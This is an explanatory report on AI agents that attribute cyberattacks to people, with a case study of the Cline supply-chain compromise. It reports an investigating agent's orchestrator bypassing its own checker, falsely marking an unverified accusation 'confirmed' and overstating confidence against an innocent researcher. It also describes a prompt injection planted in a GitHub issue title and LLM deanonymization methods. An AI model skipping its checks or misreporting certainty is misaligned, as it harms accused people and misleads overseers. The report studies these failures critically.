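# Defensive AI agents that identify people during incident response: limits, law and auditing

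## How incident responders get from network traffic to a person

Incident response means detecting, investigating, containing and recovering from a security breach. Larger organizations usually have a team for this in a security operations centre, where analysts watch alerts from the organization's computers and networks. Defensive agents now do part of this work. These are AI systems that investigate or respond to attacks on their operator's behalf, choosing their own steps and using tools such as log searches and web browsers.

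Some of the traces an attacker leaves lead outside the victim's network to an internet connection, an online account and perhaps a named person. An agent with a web browser can follow them in minutes. How far it should follow them depends partly on law and ethics, but first on how the traces are linked to a person and how easily those links can be wrong.

### What responders do, and what agents now do for them

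The current American guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines an incident, roughly, as an event that without lawful authority endangers the secrecy, integrity or availability of information, or that breaks security rules. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, teams usually finished with an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

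Monitoring tools record far more suspicious events than people can read, so software filters them into alerts. The response usually starts with triage, in which someone checks whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. Investigators then reconstruct what happened and look for indicators of compromise, which are technical signs of an attack such as a malicious file's fingerprint or a server address. Next, the team contains the attack, which means stopping it from continuing or spreading, for instance by blocking an address or revoking a password. The team then removes whatever the attacker left behind and restores the systems.

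Triage is an obvious job for an agent because there are so many alerts and most are harmless. A first-tier analyst either closes an alert or passes it to a colleague, and a closed alert may never get a second look. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded company activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. Each agent had to search the logs itself before deciding. Five common designs missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts. The team's own design, in which one agent proposes a verdict, another argues against it and a third decides, missed 3.1% and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts.

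That is a big improvement, but 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two detection rules for failed web requests, so the test mostly measures how well agents recognize one noisy kind of scanning. When their searches came back empty, four of the five common designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if the lack of results showed that there had been no attack. Agents that read too much into empty log searches may well do the same with web results.

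Investigation takes more steps. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) describe it as a walk across a graph, in which the analyst starts from one alert, picks out the accounts, addresses and devices connected with it, searches for other alerts that involve them, and repeats. Their test gives an agent 57 tables of logs from a fictional company. The right answer is always in those logs, and in the test by Tsegai and colleagues it is always "close" or "escalate", so neither test requires the agent to leave the company's records and find out who somebody is. However, the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists attack attribution as an application, alongside triage and forensic analysis.

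Agents also contain attacks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product, generally available by July 2026, designed to contain high-confidence attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts by itself. In November, Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* offered a reference design for "governed, agentic defense". The idea of automatic containment is older than these agents. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider letting software quarantine malware or move an infected computer to an isolated network, but say human handlers should still be able to choose containment actions themselves.

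### A password attack from a home connection

Suppose a company sells online to customers in Europe and the United States. One night its login page receives several hundred login attempts, each using an email address and password stolen from another website. This attack, called credential stuffing, works because people reuse passwords. All the attempts come from one IP address, which belongs to a home broadband provider, and a few succeed. The company then finds a copy of the attack script on one of its own servers, and the script contains a username and an email address.

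The company's defensive agent has the logs, the script and access to the web. It looks as if it has nearly solved the case.

### From the address to a human being

An IP address is the number that routers use to deliver data across the internet. *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau's paper for a 2010 workshop on deterring cyberattacks, compares it to a street address, which gives a location but not who lives there. The company already has the address in its login records. An attacker can forge a source address, and the paper cites an experiment in which nearly a third of internet customers could do so without detection. But replies go to the false address, so forgery suits attacks that only flood a target. Someone trying passwords needs to see whether they worked, so the address in the example is very probably real.

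The IP address seen in the traffic may not be the attacker's. A virtual private network (VPN) relays its customers' traffic, so a website sees the VPN's address instead of the customer's. Attackers also break into other people's computers and attack from them, sometimes through a chain of several. Clark and Landau point out that the owner of the last computer in the chain then appears to be the source of the attack but is really another victim.

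**Address to subscriber.** Public records show which internet provider holds a block of addresses. The provider has the customer's name in its billing records, but it can match that name to an address only if it keeps a record of which customer had which address at what time. The company responding to the incident cannot look this up itself. Providers also reassign addresses, and the 2012 edition of the NIST guidance warned that an attacker's address may already belong to someone else by the time a responder checks it.

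Address sharing is a bigger problem. IPv4, the older form of internet address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so many providers put many households behind a single one, using carrier-grade network address translation. According to *One IP address, many users*, which Giotsas and Fayed wrote for the network company Cloudflare, one address can stand for hundreds or even thousands of users, who don't know they share it.

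*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) identifies such addresses using only the number of web requests per hour. One household's traffic is irregular, but when enough households are combined, the irregularities cancel out and leave a smooth curve that rises by day and falls by night. The method breaks each address's traffic into repeating waves. It counts the address as massively shared if the strongest wave has a 24-hour cycle and the three strongest waves together explain more than 70% of the variation (an R² above 0.7). In one provider's network, combined traffic consistently passed the 70% mark once it included about 75 subscribers. Across a large content delivery network, less than 2% of active IPv4 addresses produced over 40% of the traffic, and the share from massively shared addresses is growing. An agent could run a check like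 this before it draws conclusions from an address.

**Subscriber to device.** Even when an address belongs to a single household, every phone, laptop and television in it shares the home router's public address, so an outsider cannot tell them apart. Only the household could identify the device, and only if its router kept a log.

The agent's task in the example gets much harder because criminals now rent other people's home connections on a huge scale. They do this through residential proxies, which are services that send customers' traffic out through devices in ordinary homes. Some owners agree to this for a little money. Many others bought a cheap streaming box with the proxy software already on it, or installed a free app that contained it. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks*, a public notice from March 2026, warns that this makes the consumer "appear responsible", and lists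 repeated password guessing and account takeover among the proxies' uses.

In July 2026 the FBI and several companies acted against NetNut, a residential proxy network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimated that the network had at least two million devices, and counted 316 clusters of attackers using its suspected exit points in one week of June. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* reports that attackers used it for credential stuffing, among other things. So when credential stuffing comes from a home IP address, the person living there may have had nothing to do with it.

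**Device to account.** Email providers, banks and social networks keep records of which IP addresses and devices log in to which accounts. Outsiders normally cannot see these records. Someone with a stolen password can log in as the account's owner, so the thief's activity appears under the owner's name. The FBI notice describes criminals choosing a proxy address in the victim's city so that the bank is less likely to notice.

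**From account to username to person.** A username does not by itself identify a person. The service that issued it may have a real name or a payment record, while everyone else sees what the user chose to make public. Two people can pick the same username on different sites. The username in the script could belong to the attacker, a programmer whose code the attacker copied, a victim, or someone the attacker wants to frame. The email address has the same problem, and it could also be one of the logins under attack.

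Getting from the address to a person takes five steps. If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 90% figure is only illustrative, since finding the real error rates requires experiments. The steps also aren't independent, because an attacker who uses someone else's address will probably use someone else's account too. The chain is therefore right more than 59% of the time against careless attackers and much less often against careful ones.

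An agent also doesn't have to take the steps in order. It can put the username straight into a search engine and skip the provider, the household and the login records, even though those records could confirm or refute the answer. Public material is the easiest for the agent to get, but it can suggest a name without showing that the person named ran the script.

### Four levels of attribution

Attribution is a judgment about who is behind an attack, and it can stop well short of identifying a person. Clark and Landau argue that people who ask for "better attribution" are treating several different problems as one. For incident response, it helps to separate four levels of attribution.

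| Level | What the judgment names | Defensive tasks it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | An address, server or device | Blocking traffic, isolating machines, warning other defenders |
| Account | A login at a particular service | Resetting passwords, ending sessions, reporting abuse to the service |
| Group or organization | A cluster of related activity, a gang, a company or a state agency | Predicting the next move, setting priorities, government responses |
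| Person | A named human being | Prosecution, lawsuits, staff discipline |

Responders mostly need the top two rows to stop an attack in progress, and they need them fast. A mistake at this stage often does little harm. Clark and Landau note that if a defender blocks an innocent machine for a few minutes, its user just can't reach one website for that long. Blocking a shared address affects everyone behind it. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers limit traffic from carrier-shared addresses three times as often as from others, even though the typical share of bot traffic is nearly the same (a median of 4.8% against 4.7%). A short block, or one that covers only the login page, would do less damage than a permanent one.

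Responders judge which group is behind an attack from many overlapping signals, such as malware, choice of targets, working hours and traces of language. Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, by the security firm's head of threat intelligence, argues that these signals are getting weaker. Two unrelated attackers who use the same AI agent may leave nearly identical traces, and an attacker can tell an agent to imitate a different attacker. Defenders can still recognize that several incidents are related and prepare for the next one without knowing who is responsible. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to try to determine which "threat actors" were involved, but for most defensive purposes a description of what the attacker can do and seems to want is enough.

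A person's name matters when someone intends to hold that person to account, which rarely has to happen during the attack. An FBI agent told Clark and Landau that in attribution "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person", and that network evidence does not prove a case beyond reasonable doubt. It may lead investigators to a physical location and help them get a search warrant, and prosecutors then rely on what the search finds and where the money went. A private company cannot carry out such a search. The main exception is an attack by one of its own employees, where the company already holds most of the records and has a clear reason to identify the person. For outside attackers, NIST warned in 2012 that even finding the attacking machine can be "time-consuming and futile", and advised that responders should generally concentrate on containment and recovery.

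The agent could block the address, which doesn't require a judgement about who lives there. It could also search for the username. That would be an identity lookup, which is any query meant to tie a technical trace to a named person. The search would use open-source intelligence (OSINT), information that anyone can gather from public sources and analyse to answer a question. If the search produced a name, the agent would have deanonymized the attacker or wrongly concluded that it had. Its files would then contain information about someone who may only own a compromised streaming box or have once published some code.

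The agent could then name that person as a suspect, in an internal report or in public. It could also warn the customers whose passwords worked, report the address to the broadband provider, call the police or write to the email address in the script. Nelson and colleagues recommend that designated people contact the police, under criteria in the response plan and with management's approval.

When, if ever, may the agent identify someone? What data about people may it collect along the way, and how long may it keep that data? Which of these steps may it take before a human approves them?

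## The Cline investigation of February 2026: an AI agent blames the wrong person

In the password attack described above, the agent could stop at identifying an address or go on to name a person. In February 2026, an AI agent investigating a real attack wrongly accused the security researcher who had reported the flaw behind it. The investigator published the whole session, so anyone can trace where the agent went wrong.

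### The tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent on GitHub, the site that hosts their code, to sort incoming bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. The agent took each issue's title as part of its prompt and could run commands, so anyone with a GitHub account could give it instructions by writing them in a title, an attack called prompt injection. According to *Clinejection* (2026), the researcher's own account of the flaw, an attacker could go on to get the credentials that Cline uses to publish its software.

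The researcher reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, followed up several times, and disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow about half an hour later. It also tried to revoke the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. On 17 February someone used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was that it installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. F5 (2026), a network security company, estimated that the tampered version was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours.

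Cline's advisory credited the researcher with reporting the problem and blamed "an unauthorized party" for the release. The next morning, the writer of the security newsletter mbgsec gave the advisory to Raptor and asked who had pushed the malicious commit (a saved change to a project's code) and what else they had done. Raptor is a security research system that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the newsletter's writer is one of its four credited developers. Cline had already released a clean version and revoked the right token, so stopping the attack no longer depended on the answer.

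### How Raptor divides the work

mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* contains the instructions that Raptor followed. One agent, the orchestrator, starts all the others and passes results between them. It first starts four or five evidence collectors in parallel. They search GH Archive (a public record of GitHub events), GitHub itself, the Wayback Machine's copies of deleted pages, and a downloaded copy of the code. If a published report on the attack exists, another collector extracts the indicators of compromise from it.

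A hypothesis writer then proposes an answer, but it can ask for more evidence first. An evidence verifier compares the collected items with their original sources. A hypothesis checker then tests the proposed answer against the verified evidence. If the checker rejects it, the writer revises it, up to three times by default. A final agent writes the report.

The design is careful on paper and resembles the arrangement of agents that challenge each other's conclusions, which worked well on alerts for Tsegai and colleagues. But if the checker keeps rejecting the current hypothesis, the orchestrator's instructions are to go ahead with it and note the uncertainty, so an accusation can fail every check and still end up in the report. The instructions also call for a research question specific enough to settle who did what and why, which pushes the agent beyond account-level attribution from the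 start.

### From "unknown" to a name

The first round of collectors correctly found that the tampered release matched no commit or version in Cline's code, because someone had uploaded it to npm directly from a local file. One collector also correctly concluded that the attacker's identity was "not determinable from GitHub API alone" and that finding it would take npm's internal logs, which aren't public.

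The orchestrator then read the researcher's blog post and sent two collectors to find out whether he had published the release himself as a demonstration. They found no issues, comments or code contributions by him on Cline's project. One collector still called the demonstration theory "partially confirmed", with high confidence. The other suggested that he might have used a different account. At this point almost nothing could have cleared him, since activity under his own name would also have looked incriminating.

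More searching turned up two such accounts. One had added a test script for stealing credentials to its own copy of Cline's code on 2 January. The other, whose name was one letter away from that of GitHub's automation account, had opened an issue on 28 January with a prompt injection in the title, then closed it five minutes later and renamed it "user error". The orchestrator summarized all this for the hypothesis writer under a heading that already described the affair as a coordinated demonstration by the researcher. The writer adopted that explanation and linked both accounts to him.

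The checker rejected this hypothesis because it cited six evidence records that did not exist, confused reporting a flaw with exploiting it, and had no evidence that the researcher controlled either account. The writer's next version was much better. It marked the links between the accounts as unverified and listed three possible explanations, including an opportunistic outsider. The checker rejected that version too, mostly because it couldn't find the new evidence in the main file. It also pointed out that there was no verification report; the orchestrator had skipped the evidence verifier.

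The orchestrator then merged the evidence files, bringing the total to 2,962 items, and found the original title of the malicious issue, which it called "the smoking gun". The title was good evidence of an attempted prompt injection, but it did not indicate who was behind the account. The orchestrator nevertheless wrote a third hypothesis itself, accusing the researcher again, and put "confirmed" in the file name, which in this workflow is supposed to mean that the checker has accepted the hypothesis. It sent the file to the report writer without ever sending it to the checker.

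The 2,962 items offer less support than it might seem. About 2,900 were GitHub events, many of them routine, such as people bookmarking or copying the project. The stored record of the malicious issue lists its author as "unknown".

In its finished report, under "Attribution with HIGH confidence", the agent wrote that the researcher had "conducted a controlled proof-of-concept demonstration" after 47 days of ignored warnings. But it had only "medium" confidence, based on circumstantial evidence, that he ran the look-alike account. The conclusion depended on his having run that account, so it couldn't be more certain than that. The agent had no evidence linking any particular person to the npm upload.

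The motive also conflicts with the agent's own timeline. The agent supposed that the researcher had published the tampered release to force Cline to respond, but Cline had fixed the workflow eight days before the release and, by his account, had been writing to him since 10 February.

### The corrections

The investigator first asked for the link to a 1 January blog post that the report's timeline seemed to cite. The agent answered that no such post existed, because the researcher had only sent a private report that day and had published on 9 February. It then corrected the dates.

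The investigator then asked how the agent knew that the researcher had reported the flaw and been ignored. In mbgsec's transcript, the agent conceded that its only source was the researcher's own post. It offered to look for corroboration, and the investigator accepted but then interrupted the search. The claim was probably true. *Clinejection* quotes a message in which Cline called its own response time "unacceptable", although that message is also public only through the researcher. But the agent had inferred a motive solely from the 47 days in which the report was ignored, and it did not withdraw the accusation after admitting that it could not verify them.

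On 18 February, the researcher got in touch. He explained that the January test account was his, as was another account he had used to try the prompt injection on a copy of Cline's project, but that the look-alike account was not. "This changes everything," the agent wrote. It first guessed that the attacker had read the blog post, then noticed that the attack had come 12 days before the post. A better explanation was that the attacker had found the test prompts in the researcher's copy of the project, where they had been publicly visible since 2 January.

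The agent now rated its confidence that the look-alike account did not belong to him as "high", and gave his denial as the reason. The denial was poor evidence, because a guilty person would have sent the same message. The accusation should have been withdrawn for lack of evidence before he had to write to anyone.

Parts of it remained after the update. mbgsec's transcript shows that the report still contained the "medium" rating for him as operator of the look-alike account. Its list of indicators of compromise still included his test account and a web address from his experiments. The agent corrected these only after the investigator asked whether one of the addresses had come from the researcher's blog. Mistakes in such a list can cause further problems because other defenders may load it into their blocking tools without reading the report.

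### What readers saw, and for how long

mbgsec's *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) was the first public post about the investigation. Its own text did not accuse the researcher. It praised his discovery, declared that Raptor had "nailed it", and linked to the agent's first report. Before the researcher's message the agent had changed only dates in that report, so the linked version almost certainly still named him as the person behind the attack.

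The investigator wrote the post 12 hours after Cline's advisory, which came out at 22:18 UTC on 17 February, and marked his correction 11:30 a.m. US Eastern time on the 18th. The accusation was therefore public for roughly six hours, a short time because the accused researcher works in this field and could reply the same day. Someone who owned a hijacked streaming box, or had once published code that an attacker reused, might never hear about the report.

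The final version, mbgsec's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), appeared on 19 February under the names of the investigator and Raptor. It attributes the attack to the unknown operator of the look-alike account, probably a bug hunter who had come across the public tests. This attribution is much better but still overreaches. During the session, the agent had only "low" confidence that this account also published the npm release, for lack of direct evidence, yet the final report puts both acts under a single "high confidence" attribution. If this is a mistake, it does less harm attached to a deleted pseudonym than to a person's real name.

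### Why a matching technique proved so little

The strongest-looking evidence against the researcher was that the attacker had used his method. How much a match like that should count depends on how likely it would be if someone else were responsible. In terms of odds:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if same person) / P(match if someone else)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds that the researcher did it start at 1 to 50, and that if he did it, he would certainly have used his own method. If the method were secret and a stranger had only a 1% chance of hitting on it, the match between his method and the attacker's would raise the odds to 2 to 1. If the method were public and a stranger had an 80% chance of using it, the odds would only rise to 1 to 40. The second case is much closer to what happened. The researcher's tests were public, he had open-sourced his tool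 for one stage of the attack, and another security company had already described the general weakness.

The day before it targeted Cline, the look-alike account attacked a test project belonging to the software company New Relic. Two other accounts were probing the same kind of weakness there at about the same time, and mbgsec took them for separate bug hunters. If a shared technique were enough to establish identity, all three accounts would belong to the researcher.

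The agent's other clues included a harmless payload and a deleted account, which also fit a stranger just as well. It counted the short, eight-hour exposure as a sign of a controlled demonstration too, although it was Cline that ended the exposure.

The agent showed later in the session that it could check more carefully. When the investigator asked about another account with a similar name, the agent looked up more accounts like it and compared the most suspicious one with the attacker's account. It found different active hours and no targets in common, and judged the account likely unrelated. It hadn't tried to rule out the researcher in the same way.

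### Imitated and planted evidence

Nobody seems to have tried to frame the researcher, but it would have been easy. His tool leaves a recognizable trace when it fails, and he found that trace in Cline's build records from 31 January to 3 February. He suspected that someone had used the tool against Cline. An investigator who assumed that a tool's traces identify the attacker would have traced the attack to him. Names are even easier to fake. The attacker had already chosen one that imitated GitHub's, and Git lets people enter any author name and email address when they record a commit.

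Attackers can also plant text to manipulate the investigating agent. The malicious issue title was an instruction to an AI agent running on Claude. Like that agent, Raptor runs on Claude and can execute commands, and it had to read the title as evidence. There is no sign that Raptor followed the instruction, but an attacker who expects a defensive agent to investigate could leave instructions for it, or leave someone else's username in a comment so that the agent blames that person.

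### What the agent got right

Raptor named the wrong person, but the rest of its work was useful. mbgsec credited it with finding the malicious account, issue and commits in five minutes. The file times in the transcript suggest about half an hour for the issue and over an hour and a half for the full report, which is still quick. The attacker had renamed the issue, and it had since disappeared from GitHub, but the agent recovered the original title from GH Archive. When the investigator asked about the commit mentioned in the title, the agent found it still on GitHub's servers, dated ten minutes before the issue. It later recovered three more commits from the same account. These findings all concern infrastructure and accounts, and other projects can use them to check whether the same attacker has targeted them.

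The investigator also deserves credit for publishing the full session of 282 messages and 81 tool calls. Readers of the report alone would have seen a high-confidence conclusion based on 2,962 pieces of evidence. The transcript shows that the checker objected twice and that the orchestrator bypassed it. Publishing the session also exposed the agent's early mistakes about the researcher, who had to correct the most serious one himself.

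### The rule that was missing

A fairly small rule would have prevented the accusation. An agent may name a person as an account's operator or as the attacker only if it has evidence of that person's involvement that someone copying their methods could not have produced. Otherwise it reports the operator as unknown. A service's login records or the person's own confirmation that an account is theirs could meet this standard, but a similar technique, a similar name or convenient timing could not.

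Under this rule, the agent could still have reported the look-alike account, the issue, the commits and the direct upload to npm. It could also have reported that the attack closely resembled the researcher's tests, which is a good clue to where the attacker learned the method. Until the researcher confirmed it, the agent would have had to leave out its correct guess that the January test account was his, but this would have made little difference to defending Cline or anyone else.

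The checker had in effect applied this rule when it rejected the first hypothesis for unsupported attribution. The orchestrator had written instructions to follow the workflow "exactly", but it still published the claim. So the rule would have to be enforced by software that the agent cannot skip. How strict the rule needs to be depends on how often agents name the wrong person, and measuring that requires experiments where the right answer is known beforehand.

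## How often identification is right: agent experiments and IP address errors

To measure how often an agent names the right person, experimenters need to know the answer while the agent doesn't. Someone who is truly anonymous can't confirm a guess and stay anonymous, so Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with people who had given their names openly and hid those names from the agent.

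### From a forum profile to a name

The team collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn page. A language model summarized each user's posts and comments into a description of the person, then removed details that would lead directly to them in a search engine, including personal websites, social media handles and GitHub accounts. It replaced the name of a project that the user had founded with a general description. It kept universities, locations, hobbies and technical skills, and also the names of colleagues, because searching for those names would find the colleagues rather than the user.

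The agent received this description and a web search tool, and had to identify the person or decline to answer. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. It correctly identified 67% of the people sought (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93% for precision. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

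The results on Reddit were weaker. Among 25 academics whose usernames had contained their real names, the agent got 13 right and 5 wrong, a precision of 72%. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page to get advice on a résumé, it got 9 right and 1 wrong. Many of the 36 had discussed software jobs only in general terms, which left the agent little to search for. Both samples are too small for a reliable precision figure, but they show how much recall depends on what people have written about themselves.

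One test tried to identify people whose names the experimenter did not know. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work, then had an agent search for the publications. The agent reported "very high" confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Finding a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee was, but some of the matches were dissertations, which have one author.

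Lermen and colleagues then tested their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews, and it named 11 people. The team judged nine of the names right and the other two wrong because the transcripts contradicted them. These judgments are plausible, but the researchers in both studies had no way to check their matches against the interviewees' real names.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News profiles were easier to identify than real anonymous ones. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and has probably written freely about jobs and places for years. An attacker has good reason to be more careful. The company in the password attack described earlier also has much less information, since it found only a username and an email address in a script.

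### Searching 89,000 accounts

A web-searching agent is hard to study closely because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine, so the same team ran a larger experiment with a fixed set of candidates. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The attacker in this experiment already knows the person's name and is trying to find their account.

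The method has four stages. In the extract stage, a language model turns each person's text into a short profile. The search stage converts the profiles into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and retrieves the 100 nearest candidates. In the reason stage, one model picks the best candidate or none, and a stronger model examines the proposed match in more detail. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence score, and the experimenters discard matches below a chosen cutoff. Raising the cutoff produces fewer names, but they are more reliable.

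With the cutoff set for 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymized Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model compare the candidates carefully.

At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% to 55.2% as the number of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000. The amount of text had a large effect. In a separate test, the team tried to match people's comments in Reddit's main film forum with their comments in smaller ones. At the same precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

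### Newer models

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from interviews. A language model wrote the 822 interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people. The agents could suggest several names per interview, and in the six strongest configurations with web search, only 18% to 45% of the suggestions were right. Among the names that an agent had marked "high" or "very high" in confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

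An agent's own confidence can be an easy way to filter out wrong names, but its reliability varies between models and between groups of people. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "high" were right 44% of the time, compared with 97% for those it marked "very high". Across all the configurations, 90% of the confident names for professors were right, compared with only 48% for actors. A "high confidence" label therefore means little until someone has tested that model on the kind of people it will name, and the label in the Cline report was not backed by such a test.

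Wen and Li also replaced some true details in the interviews with false ones. Several agents noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and kept the candidate they already had. The agents were right to do so here, because the contradictions came from the planted details. In a real investigation, a detail that doesn't fit may be the only sign that the agent has the wrong person.

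The newest models can sometimes name an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and no web access. It named the reviewers behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, and the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

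Success depended heavily on whether a model had learned the author's writing in training. Another model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, failed to identify the writer of any of 91 stories by unknown authors. An agent reading an attacker's messages might therefore recognize a prolific security blogger, but it can't recognize someone who has never published under a name. If it names someone from memory, there will be no web search to review afterwards.

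An agent may also name people when nobody has asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents anonymized records and other records that contained names. Claude 4.5 linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases when asked for ordinary analysis, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when asked to identify someone. A company that asks its agent only to explain an attack could still get a name back.

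### When the right person can't be found

All 338 Hacker News users had a public identity for the agent to find. In a real incident, there may be no public information linking the attacker to the traces, in which case any name the agent gives is wrong.

Let p be the share of cases in which the agent could find the true person. The Hacker News agent named the right person in 66.9% of cases and a wrong one in 7.4%. Assume that it would name a wrong person in 7.4% of all cases, whether or not the right one could be found. Then:

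precision = 0.669p / (0.669p + 0.074)

The table applies this to 1,000 cases. Its last column uses a less favourable assumption, explained below.

| Findable cases (p) | Right names | Wrong names | Precision | Precision under the harsher assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (p = 1) | 669 | 74 | 90% | 90% |
| One in 10 (p = 0.1) | 67 | 74 | 47% | 24% |
| One in 100 (p = 0.01) | 7 | 74 | 8% | 3% |

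The agent is equally skilled in every row, but when only one attacker in 100 can be found, more than nine in ten of the names it gives belong to someone other than the attacker.

The 7.4% is an assumption because the Hacker News test included nobody unfindable. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary profiles, since a well-calibrated agent should not guess wrongly more often on them. That may be too optimistic, because the agent found the right person in 226 of the 338 cases and so could not name a wrong one in those. In the other 112, it named a wrong person 25 times (22%). If it did so at the same rate whenever the true person was unfindable, precision would fall to the figures in the last column.

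One small study has measured accuracy directly. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland, simulated phone location data around their real homes and workplaces, and had an agent try to name them from public sources. They first checked by hand and found that 25 of the volunteers were identifiable. The agent named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per case. The one wrong name was for one of the 18 volunteers who were not fully identifiable, an error rate of 5.6% for that group. This is close to the assumed 7.4%, but with a single error the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 27%, so the result is also consistent with the harsher assumption.

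The agent's design probably contributed to the low error rate. The agent had to pass a check after each stage, and it could stop before looking for any names if, for example, the home address was a large apartment block. This caution also led it to withhold some correct names. In two of the seven cases where it failed to name an identifiable person, it had found the right name but didn't report it for lack of evidence. In incident response, avoiding wrong names is worth missing some right ones, because the company can still block the IP address without a name.

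Lermen and colleagues studied missing matches too, in an experiment that split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part. They used 5,000 earlier parts that had a match among 10,000 candidates and 5,000 that had none. Their formula keeps the two kinds of error apart:

precision = p × R / (p × R + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

When the candidates include the right one, R is how often the method picks it and W is how often it picks a wrong one. F is how often the method picks any candidate when none is right. Setting R to 0.669 and both W and F to 0.074 gives the simpler formula above.

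Their result looks much more encouraging than the table. They calculated that even if only one query in 10,000 had a match, a strict enough cutoff would still find at least 9% of the findable people at 90% precision. For that precision, the method could wrongly pick somebody in only about one in a million cases without a match, and the experiment had just 5,000 such cases. The calculation therefore depends on the method having made no mistakes in those cases at that cutoff. But a true error rate as high as about 6 in 10,000 could also produce zero mistakes in 5,000 cases, and precision would then be around 1.5%.

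A strict cutoff still helps a lot when matches are less rare. With one findable person in 100, the same pessimistic error rate gives a precision of about 60%, compared with 8% in the table. But the method would miss about nine in ten findable people. It would also need far more text than most attackers leave behind, since each half of a Reddit history contained at least 100 comments.

Tests on real interviews suggest that the problem occurs in practice. Wen and Li also ran an agent on all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews. It named a person in 72 of them, including some found only on a second try. They then repeated the search and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. Just 42 of the 72 names passed, and a different search method added one more. This check doesn't measure precision directly, because a correct name may fail to reappear and an agent can repeat a mistake.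 The model was also smaller than the best ones in their main test. Still, the 58% that passed is far below the 89% to 97% precision on the invented interviews, which fits the expectation that precision falls when most people are hard to find.

The value of p for cyberattacks is unknown. It is probably high for a teenager who reuses a gaming username and very low for a criminal group that rents home internet connections. A company can't assume that its own incidents resemble the teenager's.

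### Errors in the IP address link

An investigation can also go wrong before anyone searches for a name, if it starts from the wrong location. The company MaxMind sells a database that estimates where IP addresses are. When MaxMind knew only that an address was in the United States, the database returned a fixed point near the middle of the country, in the front yard of a Kansas farmhouse. According to the NZ Herald, more than 600 million addresses pointed there, and nobody connected with the house knew this until a reporter found the entry and phoned the owner.

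The couple living there sued, claiming that police came at all hours looking for runaway children and stolen cars (Courthouse News, *Reporter Rescues Couple From Digital Hell*). MaxMind moved the default point to the middle of a lake, but its customers don't often update their copies of the data, according to Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*. The couple's lawyer said that sheriff's officers visited again months after the reporter's discovery.

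The database had located the IP address only to a country, but it returned coordinates precise enough to identify a house. An agent that passes such coordinates to its next step will treat a country-level estimate as a home address unless it also checks how large an area the estimate covers.

Police usually have better information, because they can ask the internet provider which customer had an address at a given time. Mistakes still happen. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees how public bodies obtain communications records, investigates the worst ones. In 2017, IPCO and its predecessor investigated 33 errors and classed 24 of them as serious. The Independent reported that police had interviewed or arrested 19 innocent people in 11 cases, and had visited the homes or workplaces of ten more people in seven other cases. The cause was often a phone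 number or IP address that was wrong, sometimes by a single digit.

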